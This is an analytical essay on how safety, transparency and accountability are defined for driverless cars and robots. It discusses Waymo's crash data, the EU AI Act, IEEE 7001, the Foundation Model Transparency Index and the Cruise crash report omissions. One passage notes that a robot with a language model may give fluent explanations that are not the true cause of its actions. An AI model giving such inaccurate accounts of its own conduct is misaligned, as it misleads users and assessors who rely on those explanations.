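*Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract Schneier quotes, used this kind of reasoning to warn that developers couldn't "simply drive their way to safety". It estimated that they would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what they wanted to demonstrate, and that existing fleets would take decades or centuries to drive them. Ten years later, Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, passed 270 million driverless miles. But it accumulated those miles by carrying the public, so the warning was right about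 the evidence available before a service opens.

Comparing Waymo's mileage with the 273 million miles can show that the company has roughly matched human drivers on deaths only if its record contains no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. It also isn't obvious which deaths should count as Waymo's. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in August, in which a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the company's own comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. The national death rate is also a rough benchmark, because it covers motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. If the human rate on comparable city streets were half as high, the fleet would need twice as many miles.

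### Waymo's figures and an outside check

There are now enough injuries to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles through March. Waymo has since extended the data to 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

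| Crashes involving | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance alone can't explain the difference, even though three crashes is a small number. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark. Missing records are a greater concern. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and it lists a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report by publication.

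The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets (ordinary roads, not motorways) in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo's cars look safer by comparison, but without it the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

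The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research organisation funded by American car insurers. Its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies have to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

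The researchers used judgement when filtering the crashes. For example, they excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. However, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude well over a hundred to reverse the result. The figures for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result.

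In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo says the IIHS study validates its earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses agree closely, but both rely on Waymo's data. IIHS used the mileage Waymo volunteers and the crash reports it files, so it checked the company's methods more thoroughly than its raw data. NHTSA can investigate inaccurate crash reports, which gives Waymo a strong reason to file them properly.

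### Who and what the comparison leaves out

Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, because it means that empty seats may account for a few points of the 82% but can't account for most of it.

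The data have a bigger gap in the types of road they cover. The IIHS study included no motorway driving, which accounts for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and Waymo excludes motorways from its own comparison because it doesn't yet have enough miles on them. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped. None of the cities gets much snow. The results therefore apply to particular streets in mostly good weather, and are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a snowy city such as Minneapolis.

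Koopman also complains that the comparison is between a new car full of safety features and human drivers, some of whom are drunk or drive 20-year-old cars. Waymo cites a study that partly addresses this, conducted with the reinsurance company Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars evidently explain only a little of the gap. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

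The figures also combine data from many versions of the software. A bad update released in July 2026 could make the cars more dangerous without affecting any of these numbers, and its effect would take months to show up in later figures. Koopman considers this a basic weakness of judging safety by past crashes.

Finally, the claim that driverless cars are safer than people currently rests on data from Waymo's cars alone. The IIHS researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its miles.

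### The same record under each definition

If safety means no risk, no vehicle is safe, including Waymo's. The 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars are enough to show that the cars carry some risk, even if other drivers caused most of those crashes.

The evidence for a positive risk balance is strong for injuries. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver does on the same kinds of streets, and no single objection comes close to explaining the difference. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant result for deaths. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the study itself, and a simulation of crashes that people caused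 can't reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

The UN and EU rules set a harder test, since they compare the vehicle with a careful driver. Waymo's published crash rates don't directly show whether its vehicles meet that test. But careful drivers would do better than Waymo only if their injury crash rate were less than a fifth of the average, so its vehicles would probably pass on the streets they have covered. In Europe, Waymo would also have to meet the regulators' technical requirements before operating.

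Waymo does well on risk transfer for the groups it reports. Unlike the invented fleet, it has reduced pedestrian injuries by a larger percentage than injuries overall, and pedestrian crashes make up about 4% of its injury crashes, compared with 9% for human drivers. The data do not separate out children, road workers or emergency crews, though Koopman's examples suggest that these groups are among those to monitor for risk transfer.

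Absence of unreasonable risk is harder for outsiders to judge. Waymo says it decides whether a car is "safe enough" before each software release, using acceptance criteria for different hazards rather than its comparison with human drivers, and sets out its reasoning in a safety case. This is consistent with the ISO definition, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Loba and colleagues find that manufacturers' published reports on their approach to safety often lack a coherent argument.

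NHTSA's version of the test concerns specific defects, and Waymo has an unresolved problem with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past anyway. The company recalled the software in December 2025 and said it had already updated every affected vehicle in November. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update had worked, and that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

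Those incidents also count against Waymo under Koopman and Widen's limit on negligent driving. Koopman's version rules out any behaviour for which a human driver could lose her licence, and repeatedly passing stopped school buses is a plausible example. He admits it is unclear how to count violations when thousands of cars in effect share one driver. A person who illegally passed one stopped school bus in ten years might deserve only a fine, but the same rate across a fleet of 2,895 cars would mean about 290 violations a year, all from software that one company could correct.

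## Defining transparency for each group that needs it

Waymo publishes its mileage, which lets a statistician outside the company check its crash rate. A passenger whose car has stopped in the middle of a junction wants to know why, and a crash investigator wants a recording of what the sensors picked up in the last few seconds before the crash. A company could give any one of these people what they need without helping the other two. Definitions of transparency differ largely in which of these people the drafters had in mind.

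### Machine nature, explanations and challenges

The British robotics principles apply "transparency" only to a robot's machine nature, so that vulnerable users don't mistake the robot for a creature with feelings. A robot can meet this principle even if its owner understands nothing else about it.

The European Commission's expert group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means keeping records of the data and steps behind an output. Explainability means people can get an explanation of the output suited to them. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The OECD wants people to be able to understand an outcome and challenge it.

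Suppose the care robot has sent pictures of the 81-year-old woman from her bathroom. It looks and sounds like a machine, so it meets the British principle. If it logged that it had waited twenty seconds without a reply, its decision is traceable, and if it told her this, it has explained the decision. But however much the robot tells her, she can't challenge the decision in the OECD's sense unless somebody at the care company has to listen to her and can change the setting.

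The European Union's AI Act has several transparency duties, which benefit different groups. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* counts four obligations in Article 50 alone, and one system can trigger more than one of them. The table covers the main duties, with dates that take account of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. A "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one.

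| Who must disclose | To whom | What | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Providers of systems that interact with people | The people using them | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
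| Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video | Anyone with software that can read the mark | A machine-readable mark that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | The people exposed to it | That the system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | The audience | That the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
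| Providers of general-purpose models | Authorities, developers who build on the model, and the public | Technical documentation, of which the public gets only a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |

The amendments gave companies more time to meet their duties on high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

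The July amendments took machinery, which includes many robots, off the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the care robot counts as machinery, the detailed transparency rules for it do not exist yet.

Once they do, the instructions will presumably go to the care company, as they do under the Act. Article 50 gives the resident notice that she is talking to an AI system, but a provider can skip even that if the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The British drafters were worried about people who are neither well-informed nor observant. The Act does take the context of use into account, so a court might decide that the fact is not obvious to people on a dementia ward, even if it would be to an engineer.

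### A separate scale for each group

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft technical standard that starts from the groups that need transparency. They doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, so they define transparency only for use within the standard. There it means that a stakeholder receives information from an autonomous system or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

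The draft treats explainability as one part of transparency: how accessible a system's internal state and decision-making are to non-experts. A log file that only an engineer can read therefore makes a robot more transparent but no more explainable.

The standard has five groups of stakeholders:

- *Users* need to predict what the system will do, and to trust it neither too much nor too little.
- *The general public and bystanders* need to know that it is a machine and what data it collects about them.
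- *Safety certifiers* need to see how the maker tested it.
- *Accident investigators* need to reconstruct what happened and why.
- *Lawyers and expert witnesses* need to interpret the investigators' findings, and to see how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that anyone could achieve. Level 1 is something a well-designed robot would probably have already, and the higher levels go beyond normal practice. At each level the assessor has one question to settle, which is whether the robot demonstrably has the required feature. These are shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

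| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
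| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 must also meet levels 1 and 2. Designers may meet the users' levels independently, for example by offering the simulation without the manual.

Winfield and colleagues imagine a user asking a care robot questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" If the woman in the bathroom had been able to ask that, she would have learned about the twenty seconds of silence before the robot sent a picture, and could have asked the care company for a longer wait.

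In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art. A robot with a language model can now answer either question fluently, but the definition also requires honesty, and a plausible answer may not give the real cause of what the robot did. An assessor who checks only that the function exists would still pass the robot.

### Specifying a vacuum cleaner and assessing a teddy bear

A company can use the scales to write a System Transparency Specification before it builds a robot, or to carry out a System Transparency Assessment afterwards. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both uses with fictional products.

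The specification is for nextVac, a company that sells domestic vacuum robots and wants to make one for hospitals and care homes. Its staff first visit such places and talk to the people who work there. They then require transparency levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. They record their reasons for each choice, including why they didn't require a higher level. Users don't need a "why" function, for instance, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The company uses the specification to produce a first design, then assesses the design's ethical risks and revises it until the design and specification are consistent.

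This specification requires nextVac's data logger to reach level 3 without recording any personal data, which looks hard to do. Since the investigators' levels are cumulative, the robot must also be able to play back the situation around it, which in a hospital corridor usually includes patients. A camera would record personal data there, though a laser scanner might not.

The assessment covers RoboTED, a teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An earlier study of its ethical risks found, among other things, that a child might come to believe the bear cared about them, and that investigators would have no record to work from after an accident. The assessment assumes that the maker has since added a data recorder. The last column shows what the next level would require, judging by the scales above and the nextVac specification.

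| Group | Level | Evidence | The next level would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and hacking, and an interactive online guide | A "why did you just do that?" function |
| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes | Cues showing where its sensors are, and public information on what it stores |
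| Certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and a description of how the maker validated the bear | A simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 2 | The data recorder | A standard log format that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, available to them on request | Company processes for ethical governance |

The bear's highest levels for the five groups average (2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.8. A rival bear that scored 4 for users, 2 for the public, 3 for certifiers, and 0 for investigators and lawyers would also average 1.8. The rival could tell a child why it crawled under the table, but if its arm broke the child's finger, nobody could reconstruct how it happened. A parent choosing between the two in a shop might reasonably prefer the rival. An accident investigator would not, because it scores 0 for investigators,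 which the average doesn't show.

Averaging the levels also has no clear meaning. The levels rank features, but the step from a manual to a simulation need not equal the step from a bespoke log to a standard one, and the users' scale has no level 5. Removing RoboTED's data recorder would lower the average only from 1.8 to 1.4, although its makers' own risk study found the bear inadequate without one.

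Stating only that a product complies with the standard would mislead even more, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot with only a user manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues recognise this and want anyone who reports compliance to give the level for every group.

The scores also measure only whether a feature is present. RoboTED reaches its level for the public by announcing that it is a robot. A four-year-old may hear this repeatedly and still believe that the bear loves her, which is what the British drafters wanted to prevent. The standard's definition requires a form meaningful to the stakeholder, but the test at that level doesn't check whether the announcement is meaningful to a child.

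IEEE (2021) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021, which remains an active standard. Winfield and colleagues hoped that people would apply it to real systems and write versions for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare. Published applications since 2025 are hard to find. Companies may use the standard internally, but outsiders lack evidence on whether two assessors would give the same robot the same levels. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), is also organised around stakeholders' needs and classifies the kinds of information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system.

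### A hundred questions for AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, gives each company that develops foundation models (large AI models on which other products run) a single public score for transparency. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which 34 indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion.

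Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for Midjourney and xAI. Only IBM disclosed where it had licensed training data, and it reported a total cost of $10 million for its model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest, perhaps because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks more questions first.

The total hides differences between companies, just as an average would have done for the teddy bears. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but they met different indicators. DeepSeek satisfied three of the four indicators on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, and OpenAI satisfied none. OpenAI satisfied five of the seven indicators on monitoring after release, and DeepSeek satisfied none. An engineer who wants to study how a model works would learn more from DeepSeek, and a security researcher who wants to report a flaw would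 learn more from OpenAI.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The researchers changed almost everything about the 2025 edition, including the indicators, the companies and how they gathered some of the information, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open.

The change of companies is the easiest to separate out. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the scores of the four newcomers as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Nine companies appeared in both years. Adding up the individual scores and changes gives roughly this breakdown:

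| Companies | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | 55 | −3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 | −6 |
| The nine and the four newcomers in 2025 | 41 | −8 |

About eleven of the seventeen points therefore come from which companies the researchers scored. The remaining six or so come from a mix of changes in the companies' conduct and changes in the test.

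Of the test's 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones, and only nine are unchanged. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Others became easier. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and can earn some points by naming a supplier who holds the information they lack.

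The cleanest comparison would use the nine unchanged indicators and the nine returning companies. Wan and colleagues make this comparison by describing the disclosures, without averaging scores, and nine indicators out of a hundred would be a small sample anyway. They do find clear cases of companies disclosing less, which rewording of the indicators can't explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the supplier of its computing power. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for its newer model it gave the type and total hours of use without the number of chips.

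The third change was in who wrote the reports. All nine returning companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile Anthropic's and Mistral's from public sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost only one or two points on average. Five of them scored lower, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Mistral fell by 37 points, which accounts for about four points of the six-point drop in the nine companies' average.

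Some of Mistral's fall is a real change, because its 2024 score was for a model anyone could download and its 2025 score was for a closed one. Some of it may only be because Mistral didn't write its own report. Across the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a report shouldn't affect, because they depend on public information, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports were evidently less open to begin with, but the gap on these six indicators is much smaller than the gap in total scores.

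There is good evidence that Meta, Mistral and OpenAI disclosed less in 2025 and that IBM and Writer disclosed more, but not that the whole industry fell by seventeen points. Companies did become more open in 2024, mostly because the researchers, who had relied on public information in 2023, asked them for reports. Those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

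The AI Act may raise the next scores. Wan and colleagues note that it requires model developers to disclose little to the public beyond a summary of training content, and they matched their 2025 data indicators to the official template for that summary. Companies have been most secretive about training data in every edition.

### Whether disclosure brings understanding

A company that published everything on the list would score 100 even if nobody read it. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that many AI users would not read it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. Only 29% of users, compared with 73% of builders, had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they built and tested a system. Users who knew about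 them also found them less useful than builders did.

The survey covered 13 kinds of transparency, from source citations to independent audits. Participants rated the importance of each, then reported whether the AI tool they used offered it. Users, policymakers and builders all rated importance similarly, with averages of 82 to 84 out of 100. But users thought that 47% of the features were available, compared with 60% for policymakers and 65% for builders. 28% of users felt that current practice reflected their needs very well.

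Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance to get a "gap" for each group. The size of the gap means little by itself because it compares a rating with a percentage, but the difference between groups is informative because they rated importance almost equally. Part of that difference may arise because builders probably use different tools. The calculation also leaves out people who answered "I don't know", and 121 of the 400 participants didn't know whether independent audits were available for their tool. An audit does little to help users understand a tool if they have never heard of the audit, so the survey may understate the problem.

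The three groups broadly agreed on what transparency should achieve, and privacy was among the top two goals for each. But they chose from a fixed list, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than answers in their own words would be. The list may have left out, for example, the question of the farmers who wanted to know how an AI tool could tell that it would rain. Policymakers were more likely than users to prioritise knowing whether AI had produced something, which is what much of Article 50 requires, while users cared more about whether the output was true. However, chatbot users already know that AI wrote the answer, and a survey of people who had been fooled by a deepfake might have produced different results.

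Explanations can also make people overconfident. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which tools for explaining a model made people trust it too much, and Smith and colleagues describe similar results among data scientists, who are best equipped to read such explanations. A user's report that she understands a system is therefore a poor indicator of its transparency.

Disclosure can still help people who never read it. An investigator can use a data log to find out why the robot's arm hit the resident, even if she doesn't understand the log herself, and a journalist who reads a system card can warn thousands of users who haven't. For experts like these, it makes sense to check mainly that the information exists and is accurate and complete. Users need to receive the information and understand it, and the only way to check that is to ask them questions they could get wrong.

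*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, calls on an organisation to evaluate whether the information it gives users "produces adequate understanding", including of the system's limitations. It leaves the organisation to decide how much understanding is adequate.

The care company could test this by asking residents to predict what the robot will do. In an invented example, all 20 residents receive the manual, so disclosure is complete, and 17 say they understand the robot. But when asked what happens if they are on the floor and don't answer, only 7 know that the robot will send pictures to a stranger. The company should also ask about something the robot can't do, such as noticing a stroke in an armchair, because a resident who expects help that won't come is in more danger than one who is confused by the robot. If most residents get the first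 question wrong, the company could rewrite the manual, or it could have the robot announce that it is about to send pictures and give the resident ten more seconds to object.

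## Defining accountability: who answers, to whom and for what

A resident who knows when the care robot will send pictures still needs someone to complain to if it sends them at the wrong time. Guidelines provide for this under "accountability" or "responsibility", often without distinguishing the two. Both words have several meanings, and a company can satisfy one meaning while ignoring the others.

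### Explaining, blaming, paying and tracing

Suppose the robot's arm swings round at night and breaks the woman's wrist. Her family might want any of these:

- *Answerability*: somebody explains and justifies what happened to a person or body entitled to ask.
- *Blameworthiness*: somebody did wrong, such as an engineer who skipped a test.
- *Liability*: somebody pays for her treatment.
- *Traceability*: somebody can reconstruct what the robot did and which decisions led to it.

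An insurer could pay an accident victim within a week without anyone explaining what happened. Investigators might use a complete log to trace the accident to a sensor that nobody had reason to distrust, in which case nobody would be to blame.

In a 2007 article on public accountability, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a frank report on its website is being open, but it isn't accountable in Bovens's sense unless somebody can make it answer questions.

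Writing about computing in 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum tied accountability more closely to blame. She gave four reasons why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for software: many people contribute to a system, bugs are seen as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. She also warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability, because liability starts from the victim's loss rather than from what somebody did.

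"Responsibility" is no clearer. In September 2023, roboticists, philosophers and others met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that the group found the term ambiguous in both philosophy and law. They list role, professional, moral, legal, social and environmental responsibility. Fisher's talk also included "the responsibility that our robots have". In the version published two years later, *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) place responsibility with people and assign robots only causal responsibility. The arm is responsible for the broken wrist in this causal sense, but that doesn't settle who should explain the injury or pay for it.

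The seminar defined accountability as holding the right agents to account for adverse outcomes. An engineer couldn't build anything from this definition, because it doesn't identify the right agents or who may question them. It also seems to leave out near misses, which a regulator would want to know about.

### Filling in the blanks

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, adopt a more usable scheme from earlier work by Novelli and colleagues. They treat accountability as answerability and specify it with seven features: what it is for, what it covers, who is accountable, to whom, by what standard, through what process, and with what implications. For the care company, five entries do most of the work. Here they are for two invented complaints:

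| Entry | Pictures sent without good reason | A broken wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The care company's privacy manager | The manufacturer's head of safety |
| Forum | The resident, then the data protection authority | The product safety regulator |
| Standard | Pictures leave the flat only if there is good reason to think she is hurt | The arm stops within 2 cm of first contact |
| Evidence | A log of the suspected fall, the robot's question, the silence, and who opened the pictures | A log of the arm's position and its contact sensors |
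| Consequence | A longer wait, or the camera off | A repair, a recall or a ban on sales |

Leaving any row blank weakens accountability. If there is no forum, the company answers only to itself. A standard is also needed, because otherwise the privacy manager can always say that twenty seconds of silence seemed worrying at the time.

The right evidence also depends on the purpose of accountability. Blanchard and colleagues take four goals from Novelli's group and argue that an organisation should decide which one to pursue before choosing its tools. The last two columns of the table below apply these goals to the care company.

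| Goal | Purpose | Main time for checks | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Keep the actor within agreed standards | Before the robot enters a flat | Test results for each requirement, and who approved them |
| Report | Let the actor explain its conduct, and the forum challenge it | After an incident | A time-stamped log and the reasons for each decision |
| Oversight | Let the forum examine the conduct for itself | During use and after an incident | Raw data that the forum can obtain directly |
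| Enforcement | Decide what the actor must bear | After the forum has reached a finding | Evidence that nobody can alter, linking decisions to people |

An audit before release can stop a bad robot from reaching anyone, but Blanchard and colleagues note that it gives less weight to transparency. Publishing an assessment afterwards helps the public understand what happened, but does less to make the company comply. Internal auditors see more of the system than outside auditors do, but have more reason to be lenient. Blanchard and colleagues also found that where defence guidance states a preference, it is for quantitative measures. A count of how often the robot sent pictures is easy to audit but wouldn't show whether the residents had reason to object.

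### A flight recorder for robots

Reports and oversight depend on a record of the event. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight data recorder in an aircraft. The box would continuously store time-stamped records of what the sensors detect, what the robot decides and what its motors do. After an accident, investigators could compare these records to see whether the robot misread the situation, chose badly, or chose well but failed to carry out the action. Winfield and Jirotka stressed that the device is useful only as part of an investigation by people, who also have to interview witnesses and examine how the organisation was run.

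For the broken wrist, the log might show that the contact sensor registered nothing until the arm had moved 9 cm. That would suggest that the sensor was at fault rather than the software controlling the arm. A wall camera would have recorded the swing but not shown which of them was at fault.

The recorder's memory is limited, so somebody has to choose how long it keeps data. A robot that writes 1 kilobyte ten times a second would produce 864 megabytes a day and fill a 64-gigabyte card in about 74 days, after which it would start overwriting the oldest entries. That is long enough if the woman complains the next morning, but not if a problem takes three months to surface, and stored pictures would fill the card much sooner. But a longer record of someone's bathroom also intrudes more on their privacy, so the company would do better to copy and lock the minutes around each incident than to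 keep everything.

### What an injured person must prove in Europe

A log is of little use to the woman if only the manufacturer can read it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, addresses this problem. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A robot that the care company bought in November 2026 still falls under the 1985 directive.

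Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product in its own right, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control.

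Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Because a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it holds, it might be tempted to keep no log. The directive partly removes that temptation by allowing a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. A company without records would find it hard to rebut that presumption.

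The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for things used professionally. A breach of privacy is not by itself grounds for a claim. The broken wrist therefore qualifies, but she would have to rely on data protection law for the bathroom pictures. The directive improves her position on liability and, through disclosure, on traceability, but it doesn't oblige anyone to apologise or explain.

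### Who paid for what after the Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco shows that these forms of accountability can operate separately. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

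The next day, a Cruise employee telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services. He described the collision and the stop but left out the dragging, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise also omitted the dragging from a written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, adds that Cruise staff had tried to play NHTSA the video that morning, but the part with the dragging didn't play. They handed over a full copy the same day but didn't correct the report, and a second report ten days later also omitted the dragging.

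Five consequences followed:

| Consequence | Imposed or agreed by | Reason | Main sense served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresented safety information | Answerability |
| Settlement of $8–12 million | GM and the injured woman | Her injuries | Liability |
| $112,500 penalty | California Public Utilities Commission | 15 days without a full account | Answerability |
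| $1.5 million penalty | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | Answerability |
| $500,000 criminal fine | Federal prosecutors and Cruise | A false record meant to influence an investigation | Blameworthiness |

The settlement figure comes from SFist (2024), while Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, puts it at roughly $10 million. The settlement was by far the largest sum and the only one for the injury itself. The three fines, totaling about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise told regulators or failed to tell them.

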